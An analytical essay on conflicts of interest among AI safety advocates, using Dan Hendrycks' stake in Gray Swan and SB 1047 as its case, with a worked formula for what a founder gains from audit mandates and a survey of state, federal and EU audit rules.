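Experts who speak about policy should disclose their interests as well as be candid about the policy, because their listeners often can't check what they say. The American Institute of Architects requires members who speak publicly on architecture to make clear whether they are speaking for a client or other interest. Davis and Johnston explain that architects do the public a useful service either way, but the services differ, and the audience needs to know which one it is getting in order to judge it. The National Society of Professional Engineers goes further, requiring engineers who make technical statements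 on behalf of an interested party to name that party and reveal any interest of their own in the matter. Neither code binds AI researchers as such, but the reasoning applies to them too. A legislator who hears an AI researcher explain why testing matters needs to know whether the researcher owns part of a testing company.

The same standard applies to opponents of regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, attacked SB 1047 in an article for Fortune. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed Li's billion-dollar start-up and that her article did not mention it. Astral Codex Ten quoted a report that a letter from members of Congress prominently cited her article. The bill covered only models that were extremely expensive to train, so it may not have cost Li's company anything, and this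 may not have been an actual conflict. Readers who took Li for a disinterested scientist still had reason to want to know about the investment.

Running a charity creates a firmer duty than giving expert advice. Rodwin lists officers of charitable foundations among the people whose conflicts the law regulates. ASAE, an association for people who run associations, provides a model policy in *Basic Form 990 Governance Policies and Procedures* (2024). Under that policy, a conflict arises when someone with authority over an organization may benefit financially from a decision they could make in that role. This includes indirect benefits to family members and to businesses closely associated with the person.

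Under that definition, the director of a charity that takes sides can still have a conflict of interest. A defense lawyer is entirely on her client's side, but she has a conflict if she owns shares in the company suing that client. Similarly, the director of a campaigning charity owes undivided judgment to its mission, whichever side the charity takes.

A charity that wants to make AI safer has to choose which policies to campaign for, such as mandatory testing, limits on computing power, protection for whistleblowers, or a rule that developers pay for any harm they cause. A director who owns shares in a testing company has a private reason to prefer testing. Donors rely on the director to pick whatever would reduce the danger most, and so do legislators who take the charity's advice on how to word a bill. An advocate can therefore have a conflict of interest even with no duty to be impartial.

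### Auditors, officials and believers

Critics of the AI safety world often mention several other conflicts alongside this one, and some of them create different incentives. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to keep the customer. An advocate with a financial stake in a mandate has a reason to ask for more checking than safety requires. A company that sells audits and also campaigns for them could have both problems, because it would do best under a strict law with lenient audits.

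A government official who hopes for a job in industry may go easy on future employers while still in office. Afterward, as Nadler and Schulman point out, the former official may have easier access to old colleagues than other lobbyists do. The official's conflict is more serious than most advocates' because the official has public power, while an advocate has to persuade someone who has it. An organization that sponsors a bill in California falls between the two, because it can't vote on the bill but may supply much of its wording.

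Funding also puts pressure on a charity's judgment, because a charity that changed its mind about AI risk could lose a donor such as Open Philanthropy, which supported CAIS. But a donor who wants AI risk reduced is normally asking the charity to pursue its mission. The pressure becomes a conflict of interest if the donor wants something the mission does not call for. Unlike equity, a grant does not grow in value when a bill passes.

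Scholars disagree about whether beliefs and ambitions count as conflicts of interest. The US government's Office of Research Integrity holds that nonfinancial conflicts are found throughout academic research, where people want recognition as well as knowledge. In *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, Schwab (2019) defends a definition broad enough to cover threats to good judgment of any kind. Rodwin objects that every possible source of bias would then count as a conflict of interest, which would weaken efforts to deal with financial conflicts.

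Rodwin is right, at least in this case, that beliefs don't create a conflict of interest. CAIS exists because its founder and donors think AI could be catastrophic. If that belief gave Hendrycks a conflict, the head of every campaign group would have one just for doing their job. The belief could still bias how he reads the evidence, and opponents are entitled to say so, but that is a different complaint from the one about his shares. A wish for recognition is harder to dismiss, because it can lead him to act against CAIS's mission. The National Academies count it as a secondary interest but accept that rules can deal with money more fairly.

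### Changing one fact at a time

A founder might own a tenth of a young AI safety company and also direct a charity that is campaigning for a bill to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year. The National Academies suggest judging how serious such a conflict is by the risk of undue influence and the possible harm. The risk rises with the value of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's freedom to make decisions. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it.

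If the company sells the audits that the bill requires, the conflict is severe. Almost every detail the charity might help to draft would affect the company's income, including how often audits happen, how thorough they are and who may carry them out. The founder might honestly believe that annual audits are safer than audits every three years, but annual audits would also triple the number of sales.

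Now suppose the company sells testing tools whose results a developer might show to an auditor. The bill would give developers a reason to buy such tools, so the founder still has a conflict. It is milder, though, because the company gains only if developers decide to buy from outside and choose its product over a competitor's. The company would also care less about who may act as an auditor than about how much testing the bill requires of developers. If the company sold something the bill could not plausibly affect, such as a tool for a kind of model the bill excluded, the founder's shares would create no conflict over this bill.

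If the founder instead holds no shares and advises the toolmaker for free, the bill can no longer make the founder richer, which removes most of the problem. Loyalty to old colleagues remains, and perhaps some pride in the company's success. Definitions disagree about how much that matters. Rodwin includes conflicting loyalties, and ASAE includes benefits to a closely associated business, although its policy concentrates on people's own material gains. The National Academies treat a long advisory relationship as more likely to affect judgment than a single paid speech. The conflict is slight if the advice amounts to a phone call every few months, and more serious if the founder still helps set the company's strategy. A paid adviser would have a financial interest again, especially if the fee depended on sales.

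A founder who has given up shares may still have a conflict of interest if they could receive new ones later. The conflict is actual if the company has promised the shares, even informally, because the founder already has something to gain. It is potential if the company has promised nothing but could offer shares after the bill passes. Leaving the company makes a later reward less likely. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 over safety concerns, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. An adviser who stays on can't say this as convincingly unless they have ruled out accepting shares in the future.

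Finally, it matters very little if the founder's spouse owns the shares instead. A couple usually shares the benefit of an investment, and ASAE's definition explicitly covers family members. According to Davis and Johnston, lawyers who marry immediately report their spouse's investments and employer to their firm. Transferring shares to a spouse therefore doesn't resolve the founder's conflict. The case for a conflict would be weaker if the couple had separated and kept their money apart, though outsiders would have trouble confirming that.

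### Hendrycks before July 25, 2024

Until he divested, Hendrycks had an actual conflict of interest. He directed a charity whose lobbying arm was sponsoring SB 1047, and he testified for the bill as an expert. Both roles required him to use his judgment on behalf of other people. He also owned part of a company that sold a testing tool, and the bill would have given large developers a stronger reason to test. He most closely resembled the imaginary founder who sells tools. He had this conflict whether or not he ever thought about the money, and there is no evidence that the money influenced him.

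The conflict was moderate. Wiener and his staff had final say over the text, legislators rewrote it repeatedly, and Gray Swan did not sell the required audits. But several facts made the conflict more than a technicality. Hendrycks co-founded Gray Swan, which is a closer tie than occasional consulting. The National Academies note that equity in a small biotechnology company can rise steeply on the result of one clinical trial, and shares in a young AI safety company have similar potential. The law would also have affected the whole frontier industry, and outsiders were unlikely to learn of the stake before the launch.

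Hendrycks' record at xAI counts partly in his favor. Before the dispute, TIME reported that he held no equity in the company and took only a token salary, to avoid conflicts of interest. The National Academies allow that a person's past behavior in similar situations may be relevant, and his refusing equity makes greed a less likely explanation for his support of the bill. But it also shows that he already understood why the head of CAIS might not want shares in an AI company, and he applied that standard to xAI well before he applied it to Gray Swan.

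A defender could say that Hendrycks was an open campaigner and shouldn't be held to the standards of a judge. Everybody in Sacramento knew that he wanted the bill to pass. He had been warning about extinction since at least 2023, and his charity's mission called for this sort of law. Gray Swan's success would also have served that mission by making AI models harder to misuse. If his financial interests and his mission were aligned, there was nothing for the money to corrupt, and Gray Swan was right to speak only of an appearance of a conflict.

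This is a strong argument that Hendrycks probably would have supported some version of SB 1047 even if he had owned no shares, but it is weaker on the choices within the bill. Someone with a financial stake in testing and someone concerned only with safety could both favor testing but disagree about how much to require, or whether to give up a testing duty in exchange for tougher penalties. Legislators knew that he was an advocate for AI safety, but they could not infer from this that he was part-owner of a supplier, so they could not allow for it. The defense would succeed if the bill had no realistic chance of increasing Gray Swan's sales, but its testing duties made extra sales plausible.

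### Hendrycks after July 25, 2024

Gray Swan announced on July 25 that Hendrycks "has decided to divest", so his financial conflict continued until he had disposed of the shares. Any delay could have mattered, because SB 1047 was still pending in August and September. If he was looking for a buyer during those weeks, better prospects for the bill might have brought him a higher price.

He no longer had a financial conflict once he no longer held the shares and had no promise of new ones. In November he said he held no equity as an adviser, so the conflict had apparently ended by then.

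The best case against Hendrycks after that is that he kept advising Gray Swan, a company he had helped found, while leading a charity whose campaigns could bring it business. ASAE's wording about closely associated businesses could cover this, and so could Rodwin's idea of conflicting loyalties, if Hendrycks felt he owed the company his support. It is fair to call this a conflict, but a slight one. An unpaid adviser gains little when a company's sales rise, and by August anyone who followed the bill could know about the connection and consider it when judging his advice.

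## How much a safety mandate is worth to the person who advocates it

The more a founder stands to gain from a law, the more seriously others should take the conflict of interest. Any gain is indirect. The law imposes a duty on some companies, which may buy outside help to meet it, and the founder gains by owning part of a supplier that wins some of this business. The gain can shrink or disappear at any of these steps.

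### From the legal text to the founder's shares

The wording of a law determines how many companies it covers. A law for frontier developers might cover about ten, while one for every business that uses AI in hiring could cover thousands.

A testing mandate benefits suppliers only through the additional spending it causes. Gray Swan, Irregular and Apollo have all tested frontier models for developers that had no legal duty to hire them, so a mandate might mostly make voluntary purchases compulsory.

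A law may also limit who can do the work. If developers can use their own staff, outside suppliers may get nothing. If only licensed auditors qualify, a startup without a license gets nothing, but a licensed one has fewer competitors.

New revenue then makes the supplier more valuable. Investors often price a young company at several times its yearly revenue because they expect the revenue to continue and grow. The founder's share of that increase depends on how much of the company they own.

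Finally, the advocate has to make a difference. If a bill is certain to pass, it may still enrich a founder, but campaigning for it earns the founder nothing extra. Together, these steps give a formula:

expected gain = rise in the chance of passage × firms covered × added yearly spending per firm × market share × value per dollar of revenue × founder's stake

### Two invented examples

The figures below are invented. The law in the first example covers only frontier developers, while the law in the second covers many ordinary businesses that each spend much less. In both, the founder owns 10 percent of a company that wins 15 percent of the new spending, and the founder's campaigning raises the bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, say from 40 to 45 percent.

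| | Frontier developers | Ordinary businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | 10 | 5,000 |
| Added yearly spending per firm | $2 million | $50,000 |
| Added yearly spending by all firms | $20 million | $250 million |
| Supplier's new revenue (15% share) | $3 million | $37.5 million |
| Rise in supplier's value (8 × revenue) | $24 million | $300 million |
| Rise in value of a 10% stake | $2.4 million | $30 million |
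| Expected gain from campaigning (5 points) | $120,000 | $1.5 million |

The first founder gets $2.4 million if the law passes, but the average financial reward for campaigning for it is $120,000. A critic could correctly cite the larger figure, and the founder could correctly reply with the smaller one.

Some of the $2.4 million may already be reflected in the share price. If investors think the bill has a 40 percent chance of passing, they should value the stake at $960,000 more than they would without the bill. If it passes, the stake would gain another $1.44 million, and a veto would wipe out the $960,000. A founder who sells the stake before the vote can therefore keep the $960,000 even if the bill fails.

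The broader law is worth 12.5 times as much to the founder, even though each business spends only a fortieth of what a frontier developer spends. This suggests that somebody who mainly wanted to make money from AI regulation would earn more by campaigning for broad rules on ordinary businesses, unless their product was useful only to frontier developers.

### Which assumptions matter most

The formula multiplies its terms, so doubling any one of them doubles the answer. The terms that matter most are therefore the ones an outsider could misestimate by the largest factor.

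The advocate's effect on the bill's chances is the hardest factor to estimate. A witness who speaks for two minutes might add a tenth of a percentage point, which would reduce the gain in the first example to $2,400. An organization that recruits a bill's author, supplies its wording and runs the campaign might add 20 points, worth $480,000.

The amount of spending the law would add is almost as uncertain. If the ten developers already spend $1.8 million each on the required work, the law adds only $200,000 each, and the founder's expected gain falls to $12,000. This is the strongest financial argument a company like Gray Swan can make.

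Market share is unpredictable when there are few customers. Fifteen percent of ten developers is one and a half customers, so the company might win one, two or none. One would be worth $80,000 to the founder and two $160,000. In the second example, the same share means 750 customers. A software company could serve that many, but a small team of auditors could not, so the $1.5 million figure is much more believable for a guardrail than for an audit. Investors would probably also pay more per dollar of revenue for the guardrail company, because an auditor has to hire more people as it grows.

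Changing several assumptions at once can greatly change the result. Suppose each of the ten developers adds $500,000 a year, the company wins 5 percent of the total, and investors pay only three times revenue. If the founder's stake is unchanged and the campaign still adds 5 percentage points, the founder's expected gain is $3,750. If each developer instead adds $5 million, the company wins 40 percent, investors pay 15 times revenue and the campaign adds 10 points, the expected gain is $3 million, or 800 times as much. Anyone who quotes a single figure for a real advocate should explain where each number behind it came from. Nobody outside Gray Swan could have done this calculation properly for Hendrycks, because the company never disclosed the size of his stake.

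The formula also applies to individual clauses. Suppose the first bill is certain to pass, but legislators are choosing between an audit every year and one every three years. Annual audits would raise the value of the founder's stake by $2.4 million, and three-yearly audits would raise it by about $800,000. If the founder advises the legislators and makes the annual version 20 percentage points more likely, the founder gains $320,000 on average, which is more than the gain from campaigning for the whole bill in the first example. Advocates who help draft a bill may therefore have more money at stake in its details than in whether it passes.

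### What the formula leaves out

A safety mandate can bring a company influence as well as sales. Regulators who want outsiders to check AI systems have to decide what counts as a good check, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment "an open technical and policy challenge". If a regulator adopts one company's tests as the standard, that company may keep a large market share for years. A committed campaigner could value the influence over safety standards more than the sales.

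Reputation is another omission. A founder who testifies before a legislature becomes better known to potential customers, investors and donors, and keeps that benefit even if the bill fails. A company can also lose business by campaigning. When large developers oppose a bill, a supplier that supports it is arguing against its own best customers. This risk has shrunk for companies that sell to Anthropic or OpenAI, because both now support some form of outside checking.

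The formula treats market share as fixed, but a mandate attracts competitors. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of automated hiring tools. According to a legislative staff analysis in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), that law created much of the AI auditing industry, including Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl. An advocate who helps create such a market pays for the campaign, while rivals take much of the revenue. In both invented examples, 85 percent of the new spending goes to other companies.

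### How the form of a rule changes the demand

A mandatory audit creates the most reliable demand, because companies have to pay an outsider even if they see no value in it. Suppliers do best when audits are frequent and broad. But if the auditor only has to check whether a developer followed its own written rules, a large accounting firm can do much of the work, and AI safety startups may win little of it.

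A rule that requires testing without specifying who does it creates less demand for outside auditors, because developers can do the testing themselves. Sellers of testing tools may benefit more than auditors, since a developer's own testers need tools too.

Lawmakers can also create demand for certification without requiring it, by giving companies that obtain it some protection in lawsuits. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of that California bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt somebody or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

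Legal protection from a safety certificate can be worth more to a developer than the price of an audit. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit, for an expected loss of $5 million a year. A certificate that halves that chance saves the developer $2.5 million a year on average, so it should be willing to pay up to that amount. The certifier's income then depends on how much protection the law gives and how easy the certificate is to get, which makes a rule granting this protection particularly tempting for a founder who wants to sell certificates.

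Procurement conditions are requirements that a government sets for its suppliers. If a state bought AI products only from companies with an outside safety certificate, a company could avoid the expense of certification by giving up its government sales. The condition could still apply to many ordinary software businesses, so the market might resemble the second invented example more than the first. The condition's value to a certifier would depend on how much the government buys and whether it accepts competitors' certificates.

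A law requiring companies to insure themselves against harm caused by their AI systems could also increase demand for audits, even if it didn't mention them, because insurers could demand an audit before selling a policy. A founder whose company sells both insurance and audits, as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company does, could profit from both, so counting only the insurance revenue would underestimate the founder's gain.

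### California regulates auditors but does not require audits

Governor Newsom approved SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, on September 29, 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). An earlier version would have required independent audits starting in 2030, according to a staff analysis (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Lawmakers removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million a year.

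Only a duty to disclose remains. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they use third parties to assess those risks. Their report on each new model must state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The committee's staff wrote that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with such risks. A developer might buy outside testing to avoid the embarrassment of reporting none, but the law otherwise adds little demand for it. The law doesn't specify who may do the testing or set conflict-of-interest rules for testers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, was not one of SB 53's three sponsors.

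On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of SB 813's author, confirms the signing of that bill. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because they would create separate rules for California while national and international standards were still developing.

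Under SB 813, which the nonprofit Fathom sponsored, the state designates private bodies as having expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. These bodies are called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how organizations can apply and what criteria they must meet. Companies, nonprofits and academic institutions can become IVOs. The law expressly does not require any AI developer to hire one.

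Lawmakers also removed the early version's strong legal protection, a presumption in favor of audited developers. If a company audited under an approved standard is later sued over harm from its AI, the audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers still have a reason to hire an IVO, since a good audit report might help in court, but they will pay less for that than they would have for the presumption. The change therefore made the bill less valuable to anyone hoping to sell certificates.

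SB 813's conflict rules let an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant is free of the assessed company's control and can keep financial relationships from affecting its judgment. IVOs must report relevant funding changes each year, and the agency's procedures for suspending them must take conflicts of interest into account. These rules prevent a company from paying a bonus for a favorable report, but they do less to stop it from choosing a more lenient IVO next time.

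AB 1405 applies more widely. It requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law. The definition appears to leave out much of the red teaming that companies buy for their own purposes.

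The conflict rules in AB 1405 are more specific than those in SB 813. An auditor cannot accept an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable audit fee does not count. Individual auditors cannot seek work with the client during the audit. Someone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months cannot join the audit if they had an important role in the matter under review. An earlier version would also have banned auditors from working for the client for 12 months after the audit, but lawmakers dropped this provision, so an auditor can still hope for a job offer as soon as the audit ends.

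Auditors may not evaluate their own work, including any system or control they designed or operated for the client, and this rule could be expensive for safety startups. A company that had built a guardrail into a customer's product would probably have to turn down an audit that covered the guardrail. An estimate of what an audit mandate is worth to such a company should leave out its existing customers, or subtract the sales it would give up to audit them.

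AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow the existing standards of their profession. They still have to register, but accounting firms already have staff and procedures for complying with those standards, while a young AI company may have to hire the staff and write the procedures. The law could shift market share from the startups whose founders campaign for audits to large accounting firms that are rarely mentioned in the debate.

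The two California laws regulate companies that sell audits but don't require anyone to buy them. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) noted that several bills had proposed audit mandates but that California had not enacted one. The laws may still raise the value of an auditing company, because they make a later mandate easier to pass. Legislators could order companies to hire a registered auditor or an IVO without first creating a system for approving auditors.

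SB 813 also gives future suppliers a chance to influence the criteria they will have to meet. The agency must consult auditors, IVOs and other interested groups as appropriate, and its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency needs technical advice, and few people without commercial ties could give it. But the law's conflict rules cover IVOs, not members of the working groups. A founder in a working group could recommend criteria that suit their own company and then apply for designation, without having to declare an interest under SB 813.

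### Illinois creates the first compulsory customers

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the act with earlier laws that relied on developers' own compliance reports.

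According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually, starting January 1, 2028. The market therefore has a few very rich customers, as in the first invented example. Because the audits check compliance, AI safety companies are likely to compete with accounting firms for the work.

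The penalties may limit what auditors can charge. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer thinking only of money might prefer one $1 million penalty to a $2 million audit. Large companies would probably comply anyway to protect their reputations and avoid the higher penalties, but auditors cannot assume that they will pay any price.

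Further state mandates would add less to an auditor's income than the first one did, because the same few developers operate nationwide and one thorough audit could satisfy several states with similar rules. California's SB 813 requires its agency to avoid duplication where practicable by accepting audits that companies have obtained for substantially similar requirements. A founder who campaigns for the same law in state after state should expect a smaller financial gain each time, unless the states demand different audits.

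New York also regulates frontier developers but has no equivalent audit requirement, Latham & Watkins noted. Virginia has only ordered a study. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a way to license IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The coalition suggests that Virginia could be a good place for IVO startups, but so far the study has not created a duty to hire an auditor or any conflict-of-interest rules for auditors.

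### The European Union relies partly on a voluntary code

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models for major risks, in addition to doing their own testing.

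The two main exceptions let a developer skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception gives suppliers an unusual influence over demand, because each new company that qualifies makes it harder for developers to claim that nobody is available. The code does not set up a licensing system for evaluators, so a startup can enter this market without government approval. Its main safeguard against conflicts is that evaluators must be independent of the developer.

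### The FRONTIER Act would create the most valuable market

The most ambitious American proposal is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create two layers of checking. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on July 23, 2026, and referred to two House committees.

The first would apply to large frontier developers, which the bill defines as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each year, they would have to hire a third party to audit whether they were following their own published safety plans. The auditor would need relevant competence but no license. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the result. The audit report would have to disclose any conflicts of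 interest among the people who carried out the audit.

This wording may leave a gap because it mentions financial interests between the developer and the auditor but not those of the developer's founders. For example, if Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann used his own money to invest in the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a literal reading of the clause might still allow that underwriter to audit Anthropic. AB 1405's broader rule against relationships that could impair independence would be more likely to prevent that.

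The second layer would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to retain a federally licensed IVO in addition to getting the annual audit. The IVO would judge whether a developer's plan and safeguards were good enough, not just whether the developer followed the plan. It would report at least every six months, and a federal official could order extra assessments at any time. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, so going without an IVO would quickly cost more than hiring one.

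Specialist AI safety companies are best placed to do this work, and few accounting firms could do it without their help. The bill would also let an IVO hire specialists for part of an assessment, so a testing company could profit without holding a license. The testing company would still have to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules.

The first license could be extremely valuable. Developers would have to retain an IVO starting one year after the government licensed the first one able to take on work, or later if they grew large enough only after that. If other applicants were slow to qualify, the first IVO might have several of the world's richest AI companies as customers and hardly any competition. The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their willful misconduct. This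 protection would make their audit revenue less risky and therefore worth more to investors.

But the bill's conflict rules might exclude the companies that seem best qualified. An IVO would have to demonstrate "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which is harder than showing independence from one client. It would have to report its sources of funding and audit its own staff and leaders for independence. A company that earns most of its income from testing frontier models might fail this test, although any IVO would also take fees from frontier developers. The Commerce Department would have to settle this in regulations within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

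DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that an earlier federal proposal would have required all large frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs. The FRONTIER Act requires only the very largest to do so and lets smaller developers use unlicensed auditors. This change reduces the number of firms that must hire a licensed IVO, which hurts a founder who expects to win a license, but it opens a market to one who expects to fail the independence test.

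## Regulatory entrepreneurship, capture and what critics allege

A founder can stand to make millions from a mandate without having built a company around it, and the mandate can still be good for the public. Critics of AI safety groups often ignore these distinctions. Pirate Wires, for example, accused Hendrycks of seeking both money and power. Others allege regulatory capture, or claim that idealists are helping businesses disguise their commercial motives. These accusations come from different theories and need different evidence.

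### Businesses built on changing the law

Pollman and Barry (2017) coined the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for lines of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Uber is their best-known example. It sold rides through an app in cities that required taxis to have scarce licenses, and it set out to change those rules while it grew. In a 2016 draft of the article, they describe how Uber fought New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, over a proposed cap. The company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed customers a 25-minute wait and then led them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan.

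Airbnb fought city limits on short-term rentals, and Tesla fought state laws that forbid carmakers from selling directly to customers. These companies wanted to remove legal obstacles. Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, describes regulatory entrepreneurship as companies' attempts to dismantle, weaken or exploit gaps in existing rules. A company that sells AI audits, by contrast, wants lawmakers to impose a new duty on others.

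The 2016 definition still covers such a company, because it includes products that need new regulations to be "feasible or profitable". ResponsibleOhio, a group among the draft's examples, also wanted more than the freedom to operate. It spent over $20 million on a failed ballot initiative that would have legalized recreational marijuana in Ohio and given the group's backers the exclusive right to grow it.

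To prove that an AI safety company is a regulatory entrepreneur, a critic would have to show that its plans depend on a change in the law. A pitch to investors that counted on a future law requiring customers to buy would be strong evidence. Heavy lobbying would be weaker evidence, since companies with secure businesses lobby too. Barry and Pollman admit that the label is a matter of degree, and they apply it to a line of business rather than a whole company. A startup founded to become an IVO in a state that does not yet designate any would clearly qualify. Gray Swan would not, on the public evidence, because the British government was already a paying customer before any mandate existed.

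An AI safety auditor can't use Uber's tactics. Uber could enter a city first, argue about the law later, and become so popular that a ban would anger voters. But no legal gray area lets an auditor examine a developer that refuses an audit. Its customers are also unlikely to be political allies, as Uber's were, because they are the companies that would have to pay for the mandate. An AI safety founder therefore has to persuade legislators mainly through expertise and warnings of danger, which makes the honesty of that advice more important than it was for Uber.

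The usual defense of regulatory entrepreneurs doesn't apply well to AI safety founders either. Economists have long observed that a wasteful law can survive if it greatly benefits a small group and costs everyone else only a little, because only the small group lobbies hard. Barry and Pollman think companies like Uber can sometimes defeat such laws by making it easy for the public to complain, although they add that these companies are "not saints". A founder who campaigns for a mandate on thousands of ordinary businesses might create such a law. A mandate on frontier developers is different because a few very rich companies would bear the cost and could fight back, while everyone would share the benefit of fewer catastrophes.

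### Regulatory capture

In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article made his name almost synonymous with regulatory capture, even though the phrase does not appear in it. People now use the phrase for almost any case in which a private interest steers regulation away from the public interest.

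*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in The New Rambler Review, quotes a stricter definition of capture from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. Regulation must consistently or repeatedly favor the regulated industry over the public "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This definition excludes a single favorable clause or a rule that helps an industry by accident.

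The hardest part of proving capture is showing what the public interest requires. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested judging this by statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld if challenged. An agency that repeatedly departs from its statute to please an industry would then look captured. This method cannot settle a dispute like the one over SB 1047, where people disagreed about what the statute should contain.

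The strict definition is also hard to apply to AI safety companies because a testing mandate regulates developers, and the testing company is only their supplier. A supplier that shaped the rule for its own profit would meet the loose definition of capture but not the strict one. California's 2026 laws have started to make auditors a regulated industry too. The strict definition would apply if established auditors got the state agency to repeatedly write criteria that suited them and kept out better auditors.

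Accusations of capture are also a poor guide to how common it is. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* (2022) examined 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Interest groups involved in the same rulemaking disagreed about whether it was captured, even when given the same definition of capture, and groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say it was. A losing group may be right, but its accusation alone is weak evidence of capture.

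### Bootleggers and Baptists

Many American towns once had laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to shut. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) made this a general theory of regulation. Yandle, an economist and then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that the most successful campaigns for regulation combine a widely shared public concern with an organized group that stands to gain. The moral campaigners give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the profit-seekers help fund the political effort.

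The two groups want different details in a regulation. Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle pointed out that bootleggers would never have supported a ban on drinking on Sundays, because they wanted to reduce competition rather than drinking. His best modern example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive pollution scrubbers on new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the rule, as did eastern producers of dirty coal, who would otherwise have lost business to western mines with cleaner coal.

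Judging by the scrubber rule, a provision in an AI bill that brings in money for a company without making anyone safer is much better evidence of a bootlegger than the company's general support for the bill. Examples would be a clause requiring one company's tests when others were just as good, or license criteria that only one applicant could meet. But finding a bootlegger does not show that the Baptists are wrong. Closing bars on Sundays could reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profited from it.

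Yandle's theory involves two separate groups, campaigners and businesses, and their separation offers some protection. A campaigner with no money at stake can object when a business ally asks for a clause that would only raise the ally's profits. If one person has both roles, as Hendrycks did until he divested, nobody in the coalition has a clear reason to object.

### SawStop and the table-saw rule

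The closest precedent for an AI safety founder campaigning for a mandate is Stephen Gass, who invented a safety brake for table saws. The saw monitors an electrical signal on the blade. A human body conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal and the saw stops the blade within milliseconds. The user gets a small cut instead of losing a finger. In 2001 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) gave Gass's company, SawStop, a safety commendation and asked a private standards body, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), to revise its standards for saws.

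On April 15, 2003, Gass and several colleagues petitioned the CPSC to require this kind of protection. Saws with the technology reached American stores in 2004. The agency did not begin a formal rulemaking until October 2011. It proposed a rule in May 2017 and a revised one in November 2023. *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) explains the revised proposal. When a test probe simulating a finger approached the blade at one meter per second, the saw would have to stop before cutting deeper than 3.5 millimeters into the probe.

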